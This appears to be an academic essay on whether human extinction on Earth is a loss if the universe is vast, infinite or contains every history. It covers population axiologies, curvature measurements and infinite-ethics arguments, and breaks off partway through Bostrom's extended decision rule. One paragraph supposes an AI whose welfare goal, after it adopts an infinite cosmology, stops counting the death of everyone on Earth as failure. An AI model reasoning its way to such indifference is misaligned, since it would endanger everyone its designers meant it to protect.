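# Infinite and multiple-universe cosmologies and the moral weight of a local extinction

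## The question and the ideas it needs

Most people regard human extinction as one of the worst things that could happen, and they usually assume that people exist only on Earth. Several views in current physics and philosophy describe a larger reality. Space may be infinite and contain infinitely many inhabited planets. Every history that the laws of physics allow may happen somewhere. The past may be as real as the present, so that whatever has existed always remains part of reality. If one of these views is right, the end of humanity on Earth may seem to leave the total of what exists unchanged, which raises the question of what exactly it would change.

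We can compare the pictures by considering the same event in each. Suppose that an engineered pathogen kills all eight billion living humans within a year, and no colony, digital mind or machine descendant carries on in our place. The rest of reality goes on, including the distant galaxies and whatever lives in them. Most of Earth's animals also survive, since a pathogen of this kind would be unlikely to wipe out species only distantly related to us, as Mogensen (2023) notes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*. This event is a local extinction, meaning the death of all humans, and the loss of their future, in our own region of the universe.

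The condition about descendants is needed because writers on the subject define "human" differently. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, notes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom has defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life", and that Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill include any descendants of comparable moral status, biological or not. Under these broad definitions, humanity might still exist after a machine killed everyone and took over. If there is no successor of any kind, humanity has ended under all the definitions.

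The idea that the rest of the universe makes up for a local extinction is much older than modern cosmology. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Tom Moynihan on why prior generations missed some of the biggest priorities*, Moynihan, a historian, describes the principle of plenitude, the belief that whatever can happen will happen. Anyone who held it could infer that humanity would return if it ever disappeared, since humanity is possible. The Roman poet Lucretius wrote that our world was ageing and would one day fall apart, but he denied that any kind of creature could have a last member and thought that other parts of the universe must have their own peoples. Moynihan argues that the principle of plenitude, more than religion, kept earlier thinkers from seeing extinction as final, and that it lost its influence only in the nineteenth century.

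### Why people think extinction bad

Torres writes that nearly everyone accepts that extinction would be bad at least to the extent that it caused suffering or cut lives short against people's will. People disagree about what else matters. Torres distinguishes the process of Going Extinct, which in the example is the year of the pandemic, from the condition of Being Extinct, which is all the time afterwards. Torres then sorts the main positions by what they imply about Being Extinct.

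On equivalence views, all the badness of extinction lies in Going Extinct. If everyone freely decided to have no children and the species died out over a century, nothing bad would have happened. Extinction by the pathogen would be very bad, because no catastrophe could kill more people. Torres, who holds an equivalence view with some qualifications, adds that people who knew humanity was ending might suffer in ways that victims of ordinary catastrophes do not.

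On further-loss views, Being Extinct is also bad. Derek Parfit gave the best-known illustration, which compares peace, a catastrophe that kills 99% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between killing 99% and killing everyone was far greater than the difference between peace and killing 99%, because only killing everyone eliminates humanity's whole future.

Pro-extinctionists hold that Being Extinct would be better than carrying on, either because human life contains too much suffering or because humans do too much harm to other living things. Hardly any of them would welcome the pathogen. David Benatar, probably the most prominent living defender of the position, accepts extinction only if it happens because people stop having children.

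Writers emphasize the loss of future lives more often than any of the other further losses. Torres cites an early calculation by the astronomer Carl Sagan, who estimated that some 500 trillion people would be born if humanity lasted another ten million years with a steady population and lifespans of a hundred years. With today's population of eight billion, the same calculation gives 800 trillion. Estimates that include digital people living around other stars reach 10^58, though these depend on technology that may never exist.

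It is less clear that people who never exist can lose anything. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, discusses Jonathan Glover's case in which everyone alive takes a pill that makes their own lives as good as possible but leaves them infertile. Jeff McMahan judges that the pill makes things worse. Since it harms no one alive, he concludes that things must be worse because of the people who would otherwise have had good lives, and that those people matter for their own sakes. Roberts agrees that they matter, but argues that McMahan also needs the premise that the loss of never existing counts against a world in which the person never exists. One can reject that premise and still accept that merely possible people matter. Roberts holds that, other things equal and with some restrictions, extinction makes the world neither better nor worse. Her objection identifies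 a premise that an argument from lost lives has to establish, but it does not show that McMahan's judgement is mistaken.

Other people care about extinction for reasons that have little to do with how many people will live. Mogensen describes a conservative attitude, in the sense used by G. A. Cohen and Johann Frick. On this view, humanity is valuable in itself because of its intellectual, emotional and ethical capacities, and responding properly to a valuable thing includes caring that it continues. This fits how many people feel, since they want humanity to continue indefinitely but don't want as many humans as the planet can hold. Mogensen doubts that it settles the matter. Robert Nozick suggested that after the Holocaust the end of humankind would no longer be a special tragedy, and anyone who wants to conserve valuable things must also consider how many other species humans have destroyed.

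Knutzen (2023) argues in *Unfinished Business* that early extinction would also be regrettable because it would leave important tasks incomplete, a reason distinct from the loss of welfare. Masny (2025), in *Meaningful Lives and Meaningful Futures*, replies that if a meaningful history resembles a meaningful individual life, the reasons it gives us to prevent extinction differ substantially from those Knutzen describes. Torres also lists the argument from cosmic significance, which holds that without us the universe would lose the only beings able to act on grounds of right and wrong. This argument explicitly assumes that nobody elsewhere in reality can do the same.

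### The total view and the average view

Judging whether extinction makes the world worse requires a way of ranking worlds, where a world is roughly a complete history of everything. Philosophers call a theory that ranks worlds an axiology. An axiology need not fully settle how people should act. For example, someone can hold that killing eight billion people would be monstrously wrong however the resulting world ranked.

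Two axiologies recur in the debate. On the total view, a world is better the larger the sum of the welfare in it. On the average view, a world is better the higher the average welfare of those who live in it. If N people ever live, and w₁ to w_N measure how well their lives go, with zero for a life neither good nor bad for the person living it, then

- total value = w₁ + w₂ + … + w_N
- average value = (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_N) / N

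A simple calculation, which ignores the shortened lives of the pathogen's victims, shows how the total and average views differ. If eight billion further people would have lived on Earth at welfare level 6, and eight billion others live elsewhere at level 8, total welfare is 112 billion with Earth's future and 64 billion without it. Losing that future raises the average from 7 to 8. If the others live at level 4 instead, the total again falls by 48 billion, from 80 billion to 32 billion, but the average also falls, from 5 to 4. The others' welfare therefore makes no difference to the size of the loss on the total view, but on the average view it determines whether the change is a loss or a gain.

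Many philosophers count that dependence against the average view. Mogensen notes that anyone who holds the view must speculate about life on other planets and about animals on this one. Wild animals make up most of the creatures that have ever lived on Earth. If their lives are bad on balance, the average so far may be below zero, and adding people whose lives were bad, but less bad than the average, would then raise it.

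On the total view, losing the future is bad only if the future would have contained more good than bad, counting all the animals as well as the people. Defenders of the view therefore also need to forecast how good the future would be. Parfit leaned towards thinking it could be very good but left the question open. Both formulas, as they stand, assume a finite number of people with finite welfare.

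### What we can see and what we can reach

The number of people who exist depends on the size of the universe, and discussions of that size often confuse two boundaries. The observable universe is the region from which light has had time to reach us. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord 2021) gives its radius as 46.4 billion light years. Although the universe is 13.8 billion years old, the radius is more than 13.8 billion light years because it measures the distance now, after space has expanded during the light's journey. Cosmologists call the edge of the observable universe the particle horizon.

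The affectable universe, a term that Ord introduced, is the region that something leaving Earth now could ever reach. Its radius is about 16.5 billion light years. It is smaller because the expansion of space is speeding up, so that a light ray setting out today covers less and less ground relative to the galaxies around it. If a(t) is the scale of space at time t, with a = 1 today, and c is the speed of light, the greatest distance the ray can cover, measured on today's map of the galaxies, is

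R = ∫ c dt / a(t), from now to the infinite future.

In the standard cosmological model, a(t) eventually grows exponentially. The later parts of the journey then add almost nothing to R, so R stays finite even though the journey never ends. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) gives 16.6 billion light years for the same integral, using slightly different measured constants.

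Volume is proportional to the cube of the radius, so the affectable universe has about 4.5% of the volume of the observable one. This agrees with Ord's statement that we could ever affect fewer than 5% of the galaxies we can see. According to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), most of the galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field, a long-exposure photograph of a tiny patch of sky, already lie outside the affectable universe, and we will never see them as they are today. Ord warns that the figures hold only if the expansion keeps accelerating as the standard model predicts.

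Cosmologists generally expect the same pattern of galaxies to continue beyond both boundaries. The universe may be infinite, or it may be finite and close on itself like the surface of a sphere. If it is finite, the evidence suggests that it is still much larger than the part we can see. Human extinction from the pathogen can make no difference to anything more than 16.5 billion light years from Earth.

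### Four reasons for thinking that nothing is lost overall

Someone who accepts all this may still say, for any of four reasons, that a local extinction is no loss to reality as a whole.

1. The unchanged sum. If the universe holds an infinite amount of welfare, subtracting a finite amount leaves an infinite amount of the same size. Bostrom (2016), in *Infinite ethics*, argues that this threatens any ethics that adds up value across the world, since no finite act would then make the world better or worse, a result he calls infinitarian paralysis.

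2. Surviving duplicates. A duplicate is a person, planet or civilisation elsewhere that matches one here exactly or very closely. If there are duplicates of humanity and some of them outlive us, then humanity as a kind of thing has not died out, and somebody just like each victim is still alive.

3. Every outcome anyway. Knutzen, in *Every History*, combines two hypotheses: that the universe contains every physically possible finite history, and that nothing we do affects which histories are actual. In some of them humanity lasts for billions of years, and in others it dies out in the Pleistocene. The pathogen would settle only which sort of history ours is.

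4. The permanent past. Eternalism is the view that past, present and future things are equally real. If it is true, the eight billion lives remain part of reality after the last of them ends, as do all the lives before them. The philosopher Günther Anders thought nearly the opposite. Torres quotes his claim that extinction would bring a "second death" on everyone who had ever lived, after which it would be as though they had never been.

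These are different claims, and any of them could fail while another held. If the universe held endless happy creatures but none was remotely human, the sum could stay infinite with no duplicate of us. A duplicate Earth could survive in a large finite universe, where the sum would fall when our Earth died. Every possible history could occur in a universe that held only finitely many histories, so the third reason doesn't need an infinite sum. Duplicates could survive even if many possible histories never occurred. The past could be permanent in a universe with one inhabited planet, and it could no longer exist in an infinite universe full of copies. Knutzen makes one of these distinctions himself, presenting his argument as separate, at least on its face, from the puzzles about adding up infinite value.

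The same four reasons could matter to an artificial agent. Its designers might, for example, give it the goal of making the world contain as much human welfare as possible, when both they and the system take "the world" to mean roughly the Earth and its future. If the system then learns some cosmology and comes to believe that the world is infinite, or that every history occurs in it, the goal will cover far more than anyone had in mind. In AI safety, this is called an ontological shift. The system might then no longer count the death of everyone on Earth as a failure to meet the goal.

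## A vast but finite universe

Many people feel that human extinction matters less because the universe is so large, even if it is finite. Suppose the universe is finite, and that 10^24 people would live in it over its whole history with a mean welfare of 5. The pathogen then prevents eight billion future lives on Earth, which would have had a mean welfare of 6. On the total view, the loss is again 48 billion units of welfare, however many people live elsewhere. A larger population elsewhere makes the loss a smaller fraction of total welfare, here about one part in 10^14, but that fraction doesn't matter on the total view. Anyone who thinks the loss matters less in a larger universe therefore needs an axiology other than the total view.

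### The average in a crowded universe

The average view is the obvious candidate. If n people with mean welfare m drop out of a population of N people with mean welfare M, the average changes by

−n(m − M) / (N − n).

In the example, the average falls by about 8 × 10^-15. If the lost lives would have had a mean welfare of 4, the average rises by the same amount, even though a life at level 4 is good. The pathogen's victims need a separate calculation because they have already lived and still count toward the average. If early death lowers each victim's lifetime welfare by 3, the average falls by 2.4 × 10^-14, however well or badly people live elsewhere.

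These numbers are tiny, but so is the effect of every other act on the average view. Making one person better off by one unit raises the average by 10^-24, so preventing the loss of the future lives at level 6 is worth eight billion such improvements. In a universe with a million times as many people, both effects would be a million times smaller, so the ratio would still be eight billion.

Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, prove a general result of this kind. Their background population consists, roughly, of everyone whose existence and welfare are the same whichever option we choose. As it grows, the average view comes to rank our options in the same way as a critical-level view, which scores an option by the sum

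(w₁ − c) + (w₂ − c) + … + (w_n − c).

The sum covers only the n people the option adds to the background population, and c is the background population's average welfare. The proof uses the fact that adding n people to a background of Z people changes the average by exactly this sum divided by n + Z. When Z is far larger than n, the divisor is nearly the same for every option, so the option with the larger sum has the higher average. The critical-level view is additive, meaning that each life's contribution doesn't depend on what other lives are like. Carl Shulman had already sketched the argument, without the formal results, in his blog post *population ethics and inaccessible* (2014).

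Tarsney and Thomas also consider a case in which ten billion people exist at welfare 1, and we can either raise them all to 2 or create some number of new people at 1.5. Without a background population, the average view favors raising the ten billion, however many new people we could create. A background population can reverse this. If 10^20 others exist at welfare 0 and we could create 10^17 new people, raising the ten billion gives an average of about 2 × 10^-10, while creating the new people gives about 1.5 × 10^-3.

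The practical question about extinction is how much welfare the present generation should give up to make it less likely. Tarsney and Thomas assume a present generation of 10^10 people at welfare 1, a possible future of 10^17 people at welfare 2, a background average welfare of 0 and a 50% chance of catastrophe. They calculate the rate at which small losses of present welfare balance small cuts in the risk. The last column below converts their rates into the cut in risk that would justify giving up 2% of present welfare.

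| View and size of background | Welfare worth giving up per unit of risk | Cut in risk worth 2% of present welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Average view, no background | 2 | 1 in 100 |
| Average view, 10^13 | 4,000 | 1 in 200,000 |
| Average view, 10^20 | 20 million | 1 in a billion |
| Critical-level view, any size | 20 million | 1 in a billion |

Earth's past alone may supply backgrounds of these sizes. Tarsney and Thomas estimate that at least 6.6 × 10^17 mammals have lived since the extinction of the dinosaurs, assuming that 10^11 are alive at any time and a tenth of them die each year. The same method gives 5 × 10^20 vertebrates over 500 million years. If a mouse should count for less than a person, the mammals can be weighted by brain cells and lifespan, which cuts their number to about 10^13, still a thousand times the present human population. Life elsewhere could add far more, since the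 whole universe appears to be at least 154 times larger than the part we can reach.

The result is limited when the future population is larger than the background population. In the table's second row, the importance of avoiding extinction depends on the size of the background population and hardly at all on the number of future people. If humanity could have 10^52 descendants, Earth's past animals would be far too few to make the average view match the critical-level view. Only a much larger population elsewhere could make them match, and its existence is speculative.

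A defender of the average view could try to exclude the background by averaging only over people in our causal future, the part of the world our present acts can still influence. Tarsney and Thomas reply that this gives up the aim of making the world as a whole better and sets people who share the same theory against each other. For example, suppose one agent must create either a person at welfare 0 who lives only today or a person at −1 who lives only tomorrow. Tomorrow a second agent must create either three people at 5 or one person at 6.

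- If the first agent creates the person at 0, the second creates the single person at 6, since nobody else is then in the second agent's causal future. The first agent's average is 3.
- If the first agent creates the person at −1, the second creates the three people at 5 to dilute the bad life. Both agents' averages are 3.5.

The first agent therefore creates the miserable person. Both agents would have preferred the person at 0 followed by the three at 5, which gives averages of 3.75 and 5.

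### A different zero point

The result gives defenders of the average view a reason to treat extinction as very important, but it doesn't show whether extinction is a loss. On the total view, a life adds value if its welfare is above zero. On the average view with a large background, it adds value only if its welfare is above the background average. If that average is 5, each human life at 4 counts as −1. The 800 trillion people who might live on Earth over the next ten million years would then make the world worse by 800 trillion units, even though they all had good lives. Here a large background makes the average view's verdict on humanity much more negative, because the supposed harm now grows with the number of future people.

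Nobody knows the background average. Tarsney and Thomas consider it plausible that most of the background consists of small animals, many of which die very young. The average would then be close to zero and perhaps slightly negative, and the average view would have nearly the same implications for human extinction as the total view. If the background consists mainly of advanced civilisations, the average could be very high, very low or anything in between. On the average view, our extinction is therefore most likely to be an improvement if the universe is full of flourishing civilisations.

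If the average is negative, adding bad lives can raise it, as with the wild animals mentioned earlier. Mogensen discusses a starker example, Parfit's Hell Three, in which tyrants make most people's lives much worse than nothing and promise that any children these people have will suffer slightly less. The average view implies that having the children would be better, which most population ethicists find extremely implausible. But when Mogensen and several colleagues asked non-philosophers to compare concrete populations, the respondents tended to judge adding bad lives good if it raised the average. When asked about such additions in the abstract, they tended to call them mildly undesirable, with a mean rating of 3.31 on a seven-point scale where 4 was neutral.

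The moving zero point also makes people who hold the average view easier to manipulate. Tarsney and Thomas imagine that we hold this view while the inhabitants of the Andromeda galaxy hold the total view. The Andromedans could create a vast number of creatures with welfare near zero and send us proof. The background average would then be roughly zero, and we would have to act almost as the Andromedans wanted. Tarsney and Thomas don't consider this a weighty reason to reject the average view, since nearly every agent can be exploited in some way.

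### When further lives add less and less

Some philosophers think that more good lives make the world better, but that each additional life adds less than the one before. Thomas Hurka introduced the best-known version, the variable value view. In its simplest form,

value = average welfare × g(N),

where g(N) increases with the number of people N, in smaller and smaller steps, towards a ceiling. One possible choice is g(N) = N / (N + 10^12). With ten billion people in existence, g is almost a straight line and the view behaves much like the total view. With 10^24 people at an average of 5, one more person at level 6 adds about 5 × 10^-36 by making the population larger and about 10^-24 by raising the average. The contribution from size has practically vanished, and what remains is the average view.

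Tarsney and Thomas prove that variable value views also approach the critical-level view as the background population grows. They can't say in general how large the background must be, because g might stay nearly linear up to any given population size. An earlier version of the paper, *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020), therefore applied its conclusion about existential catastrophe to these views only "more tentatively". But a variable value view doesn't generally justify neglecting extinction in a universe with a large background population, because once g is nearly flat, the benefits of our other acts shrink along with the loss from extinction, as they do on the average view.

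The result is different if only civilisations have diminishing value while the welfare of individuals keeps its full weight. Suppose one civilisation is worth 1 unit, a second adds 1/2, a third 1/4 and so on. If there are a hundred, losing ours removes about 1.6 × 10^-30 units, and relieving one person's headache could easily be worth more. In this case, the size of the universe does make the loss of one civilisation small compared with the other things we care about.

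Even so, the discount applies only to the value of having one more civilisation. The eight billion deaths still count in full, and so do the lost future lives if those count at all. The discount also depends on the other civilisations surviving. If all hundred neglected their own survival because of the discount and died out, nearly 2 units would be lost in total.

### Whether anyone else is there

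A view of this kind requires other civilisations, and a large universe needn't contain any. Kahane (2013), in *Our Cosmic Insignificance*, argues that people who feel insignificant under the night sky confuse the universe's size with the presence of others in it. He distinguishes a thing's value from its significance, which is the attention and concern it deserves given whatever else of value is in view. Pain is as bad in a vast universe as in a tiny one, so size doesn't reduce value. Significance can fall while value stays the same, as when a stain on your suit stops mattering because you have just seen a tragedy. But empty space and lifeless stars contain nothing whose value could reduce our significance.

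Kahane's answer depends on whether comparable life exists elsewhere. If life exists only on Earth, humans and other animals may be the only things of value in the universe, and our extinction might be the end of intelligent life everywhere. If there are many other civilisations, our significance is "massively diluted" and, from the cosmic standpoint, it makes little difference whether we continue. He adds that we would also lose any extra value from being the only ones of our kind, but the dilution doesn't depend on that.

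Kahane wrote in 2013 that there was no evidence of life beyond Earth, and Mogensen reported the same ten years later. Mogensen cites an estimate of roughly 10^20 Earth-like planets in the observable universe, most of them older than Earth. The lack of evidence for life on so many planets may mean that Earth is unusual, perhaps because technological species rarely evolve even where complex animals are common. According to Kahane, we don't yet know whether human extinction would be a cosmic disaster or a minor event.

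### From a tiny share to a tiny reason

Even if we are one civilisation among billions, it doesn't follow that we have correspondingly little reason to prevent our own extinction. Kahane's remarks about individuals suggest why. He points out that each of us is already insignificant on Earth, because billions of other people live here. Yet the reason to save a drowning child has not halved since the 1970s, even though the world's population has doubled.

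The stain on the suit is a poor model for our choice. Part of the reason to ignore the stain is that the victims of the tragedy need your help and attention. Civilisations outside the affectable universe can't receive anything from us, so work to prevent extinction on Earth takes nothing away from them. They may still affect how a spectator of the whole universe should divide its concern, which is closer to Kahane's subject. Kahane also says that being alone would give our survival a cosmic urgency on top of our self-interested and human-centred reasons. If we discovered that we weren't alone, we would lose only that urgency.

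A small share makes the reason to prevent extinction small only if something else keeps its full weight while the loss from extinction shrinks. This would happen if someone weighed changes in the universe's average welfare against their own comfort at a fixed rate. Almost any inconvenience would then outweigh a fall of 8 × 10^-15 in the average. But a famine that lowered the lifetime welfare of ten million people by 3 units each would lower the average by only 3 × 10^-17, so this person would have even less reason to prevent the famine.

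## An infinite flat universe and the unchanged sum

The calculations for a finite universe subtracted a finite loss from a finite total. If space is infinite and has inhabited planets throughout, there is no finite total to subtract from. Whether space is infinite depends partly on its curvature, which astronomers can measure.

In flat space the angles of every triangle add up to 180 degrees. In positively curved space the angles of a large triangle add up to more, as they do on a globe, and in negatively curved space they add up to less. Cosmologists measure curvature with the parameter Ω_K, which is zero if space is flat, negative if space is positively curved ("closed"), and positive if space is negatively curved ("open"). In the simplest case of each kind, closed space is finite, while flat and open space are infinite.

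### What the curvature measurements show

One of the latest figures comes from DESI, an instrument in Arizona that maps galaxies and quasars. *DESI DR2 Results IV* (2026) combines these maps with the cosmic microwave background, the oldest light we can see, and derives Ω_K = 0.0021 ± 0.0011. This is about two standard deviations from zero, on the open side, and a deviation that large arises by chance about one time in twenty.

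Other combinations of data give different answers. According to *SPT-3G D1* (2025), microwave background data from telescopes at the South Pole and in Chile are consistent with flat space, with an uncertainty of about 0.008. Adding DESI's maps gives 0.0051 ± 0.0017, three standard deviations towards open space. *Cosmological constraints from a joint DESI DR1 Full-Shape and DR2 BAO* (2026) puts the deviation at 2.4 standard deviations, which falls below two if researchers analyse the microwave background differently. *Stress-testing the spatially flat Universe* (2026) notes that the Planck satellite's 2018 data, on their own, had pointed towards closed space. Since the size and even the sign of the deviation depend on which data researchers combine, it would be premature to conclude that space is curved.

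If space is curved, the curvature is very slight. *It's All Ok* (2025) calculates that a two-standard-deviation hint of open space corresponds to a radius of curvature of about 21 Hubble lengths. That is some 300 billion light years, more than six times the radius of the observable universe.

No measurement with a margin of error can show that Ω_K is exactly zero. If its true value were −0.0001, which is less than a tenth of DESI's uncertainty, space in its simplest closed form would be finite and have about 140,000 times the volume of the observable universe. Astronomers may never be able to exclude this. Most cosmologists think the early universe went through inflation, a brief period of extremely rapid expansion, which should have reduced any curvature far below what current instruments can detect.

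### Flat spaces that are finite

Even exact flatness would not prove that space is infinite. In *The Topology of the Universe*, Copi, Mihaylov and colleagues (2026) call inferring the overall shape of space from its curvature a "long-standing misconception". Curvature is local, while topology, the way the parts of space connect overall, is global. In some video games, a character who walks off the right edge of the screen reappears on the left. The screen is flat everywhere, but the character's world is finite and has no edge. The three-dimensional version, called a 3-torus, is one of 18 possible topologies for flat space, some finite and some infinite. Negatively curved space can also be finite, so the hint of open space doesn't settle the matter either. Einstein's equations do little to settle it, because they govern space locally and hold equally well in all these shapes.

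If space were a small enough torus, we would see the same places in more than one direction. The microwave background reaches us from a sphere around us with a diameter of roughly 90 billion light years. In a torus narrower than that, the sphere would overlap with itself, and the same pattern of temperatures would appear around two different circles in the sky. Searches have found no such circles, which implies that any route around the universe that starts and ends at our position is at least 98.5% as long as the sphere's diameter.

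As Copi and colleagues point out, this limit covers only routes through our position, and in some flat shapes the shortest route elsewhere could be one-sixth as long. The Planck team also tested for subtler statistical traces, but only for two topologies and a narrow range of sizes. In principle, the temperature patterns could reveal some flat shapes in which the shortest route through us is up to about 1.3 times the diameter. A much larger torus would look the same to us as infinite space.

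Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Repetition and Value in an Infinite Universe*, nevertheless considers an infinite universe the most natural extension of standard physics. A universe with an edge would need special laws for particles that arrive there, and he thinks the measured flatness of space counts against a universe that closes on itself. The argument against an edge is good, but flatness counts only against a small sphere, not against a torus or a very large sphere. Infinite space is therefore a serious possibility, and perhaps the simplest one, but the observations don't establish it.

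### How the total stays the same

Bostrom argues from an infinite universe to infinitarian paralysis in five steps.

1. If there are infinitely many planets, then with probability one there are infinitely many people. Infinitely many of them are happy and infinitely many are unhappy.
2. For some fixed amount ε greater than zero, infinitely many lives are worth at least ε and infinitely many are worth −ε or less. The world therefore contains infinite positive value and infinite negative value. The fixed amount is needed because infinitely many shrinking values, such as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, can have a finite sum.
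3. Humans can do only a finite amount of good or bad.
4. Adding a finite quantity to an infinite one, or subtracting it, leaves the infinite quantity the same size.
5. Every act open to us therefore has the same effect on the total good and the total bad in the world, namely none.

For the first step, Bostrom assumes that planets continue without end and that each has some chance of life. Infinite space alone would not be enough, because an infinite universe might hold finitely many people if matter filled only a finite part of it or if life could arise only once.

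The fourth step relies on cardinal arithmetic, the mathematics of the sizes of collections. Two collections have the same size if we can pair off their members with nothing left over. If we delete the first eight billion numbers from the list 1, 2, 3, …, we can pair 8,000,000,001 with 1, 8,000,000,002 with 2 and so on for ever. The shortened list is therefore the same size as the original. Mathematicians call this size ℵ₀ (aleph-zero), and for every finite n,

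ℵ₀ − n = ℵ₀.

Extinction therefore does not change the total good in Bostrom's infinite world, but it reduces the total by 48 billion units in a finite universe of any size.

The average view has the same problem, since a finite change doesn't alter an average taken over infinitely many people. In a vast finite universe, the loss from extinction is still far larger than the benefit of improving one life, but here both effects are exactly zero. Theories that combine a total with other moral rules give less guidance here. A rule against killing would still forbid releasing the pathogen, but the reason to stop one that arose naturally would have to come from something other than the total.

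Bostrom thinks it absurd that causing a second holocaust and preventing one could be ethically equivalent. He holds that a theory with this implication must be repaired or abandoned, so he doesn't conclude that extinction is a matter of indifference.

If the pathogen somehow reached every second inhabited planet in the universe, infinitely many people would die, but the remaining good would still be infinite and of the same size. Anyone who finds a local extinction harmless because the total is unchanged would have to say the same about the extinction of half the civilisations in existence, which is a further reason to distrust the unchanged sum. Tarsney and Wilkinson (2022), in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, make a similar point about what they call naive risk-neutral totalism, which ranks worlds only by their totals. This view can't rank one world above another when both totals are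 infinite, even if everyone in the first is better off.

### Equal or incomparable

"The total is unchanged" can mean either that the worlds with and without the extinction are equally good or that adding up value fails to rank them. In Tarsney and Wilkinson's terms, two worlds are equally good if each is at least as good as the other, and incomparable if neither is. Their formulation of the total view counts worlds with the same finite total as equally good but leaves open how two worlds with the same infinite total compare.

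If the universe contained infinitely many good lives and no bad ones, both worlds would have the same infinite total, and one could at least argue that they were equally good. Bostrom's world also contains infinitely many bad lives, so its net value is ∞ − ∞, which has no definite answer. Consider an endless row of people whose lives are worth 1 and −1 in turn:

- (1 − 1) + (1 − 1) + (1 − 1) + … = 0
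- 1 + (−1 + 1) + (−1 + 1) + … = 1
- (1 + 1 − 1) + (1 + 1 − 1) + … = ∞

The third line takes two good lives for each bad one, which is possible because there are infinitely many of both. The total for the same people is 0, 1 or infinity, depending on how we group them.

Comparing the good with the good and the bad with the bad doesn't seem enough to show that a world with a local extinction is as good as one without it. Extinction leaves both amounts at ℵ₀, so the worlds match on both counts. But a universe with a million happy people for every miserable one also matches a universe with a million miserable people for every happy one. If matching made worlds equally good, these two universes would be equally good, which is hard to believe.

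Incomparability is therefore the better description of Bostrom's case. *Aggregation in an infinite, relativistic universe* similarly concludes that in a realistic infinite universe, standard aggregative theories can't compare any of the outcomes people actually choose between. This weakens the argument that extinction is no loss. Equality would mean that the world is just as good after the pathogen, but incomparability means only that adding up value gives no answer, so other methods might still show a loss.

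### Smith's argument for moral nihilism

Quentin Smith (2003), in *Moral Realism and Infinite Spacetime Imply Moral Nihilism*, argues that if the future is infinite, it doesn't morally matter what humans or any other agents do. He calls this moral nihilism, even though he believes that everything has value, including empty space.

In *Two Challenges to Moral Nihilism*, Almeida (2010) sets out the argument before criticising it. If space is divided into equal cubes and the future into equal periods, each cube has at least one unit of value in each period. There are infinitely many cubes, so the universe has infinite value. An act is morally indifferent, by definition, if it makes no difference to the total value of the universe. No act we can perform changes an infinite total, so every such act is morally indifferent.

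Unlike Bostrom's argument, Smith's doesn't require life on any other planet. If he is right, the pathogen doesn't change the total value even if humans are the only intelligent beings that will ever exist, because empty space keeps the total infinite. But his argument depends on a very strange account of value. Smith infers that his own life is worth less than his being dead, because his whole life has finite value while the particles of his body will have value forever. By the same reasoning, the atoms of the pathogen's victims would be worth more than the victims' lives. Almeida finds it hard to see what could give empty space any value, but he notes that weaker, utilitarian assumptions lead to similar nihilistic conclusions.

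Almeida makes two objections. In the first, he imagines infinitely many people, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each spends as many seconds in hell as their number, then goes to heaven forever. At every moment, infinitely many people are in hell and only finitely many are in heaven. Yet each person's life is good overall, and the sum of all the lives is infinitely positive. Almeida concludes that finite contributions can greatly improve a world containing infinite disvalue. The example shows that adding up value by moments and by lives can give opposite results. But the improvement takes infinitely many contributions, so Smith can accept Almeida's conclusion while denying that any single contribution changes the total.

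The second objection imagines infinitely many walls along two miles of road, each thinner than the last and each worth one unit. A bulldozer demolishes them one by one and reaches the end in a finite time. According to Smith, no single demolition makes the world worse. Because "equally as good as" is transitive, Almeida infers that the world with no walls is as good as the world with all of them, which is plainly false.

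This inference doesn't work. Transitivity connects the first world only to worlds a finite number of steps away, and each of those still has infinitely many walls standing. The empty world comes after infinitely many steps, with no world immediately before it, so transitivity doesn't connect the first world to it. Smith can consistently say that the whole drive destroys infinite value even though no single demolition reduces the total.

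A more promising response is to reject Smith's definition of moral indifference, on which an act is indifferent whenever it leaves the total value unchanged. The pathogen's victims lose decades of life, and their deaths are no less bad for them because the universe has infinite value. If their loss gives us a reason to act, the definition is wrong. It is plausible in a finite universe, where a loss to one person lowers the total unless someone else gains. In an infinite universe, a person can lose and no one gain while the total stays the same, and Smith does not show why the total should then take priority over the loss.

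### Why a small credence is enough

The evidence leaves open whether space is infinite, but an agent that maximises expected value can't set the problem aside until cosmologists know more. Expected value is the average value of the possible outcomes, each weighted by the agent's credence, or degree of belief, that it will occur.

Imagine that a vaccine would certainly stop the pathogen, that the agent is 99% confident that the world is finite, and that a finite world without the vaccine would have total value V. The agent gives the remaining 1% to a world with infinitely many good lives and no bad ones. The two expected totals are

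- with the vaccine: 0.99 × (V + 48 billion) + 0.01 × ∞ = ∞
- without the vaccine: 0.99 × V + 0.01 × ∞ = ∞.

The 48 billion units have disappeared from the expected totals, even though the agent is nearly certain that they are at stake. If the infinite world also contains infinitely many bad lives, ∞ − ∞ replaces ∞ in both lines and neither expected total is defined. Reducing the credence doesn't help, since any positive fraction of infinity is infinite. Schwitzgebel uses a credence of 0.01% and gets the same result. Only a credence of exactly zero would avoid this problem, and no astronomical evidence could justify that.

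Bostrom points out that an infinite world is more likely, on current evidence, than a meltdown at any particular nuclear reactor. If the agent ignored possibilities below some probability threshold, a threshold high enough to exclude the infinite world would also exclude nuclear accidents from moral consideration.

Adding up only the consequences of an act may not be enough either. Schwitzgebel argues that if time never ends, almost every act has infinitely many effects. Raising your hand deflects particles of light, which disturb other particles, and over an unlimited future the disturbance eventually changes which people are born in some distant galaxy. This depends on new galaxies continuing to form after our region of the universe has run down, which he considers plausible but speculative. If he is right, giving to charity and burning down a neighbour's house both have infinitely many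 good and bad consequences. The total for both acts is then infinitely positive if we assume that good prevails in the long run, infinitely negative if we assume that bad does, and undefined if we assume neither.

### Letting the finite case decide

There is a natural reply to all this. If nothing we do matters in an infinite world, we can ignore that possibility and choose whatever is best if the world is finite. The vaccine makes no difference in one case and saves 48 billion units in the other, so the agent should use it. Bostrom develops this idea into what he calls the extended decision rule, which has two steps:

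1. Choose the acts that do most to raise the probability of infinite good with at most finite bad, minus the probability of infinite bad with at most finite good.
2. If several acts tie, choose the one with the highest expected value on the assumption that the world is finite.

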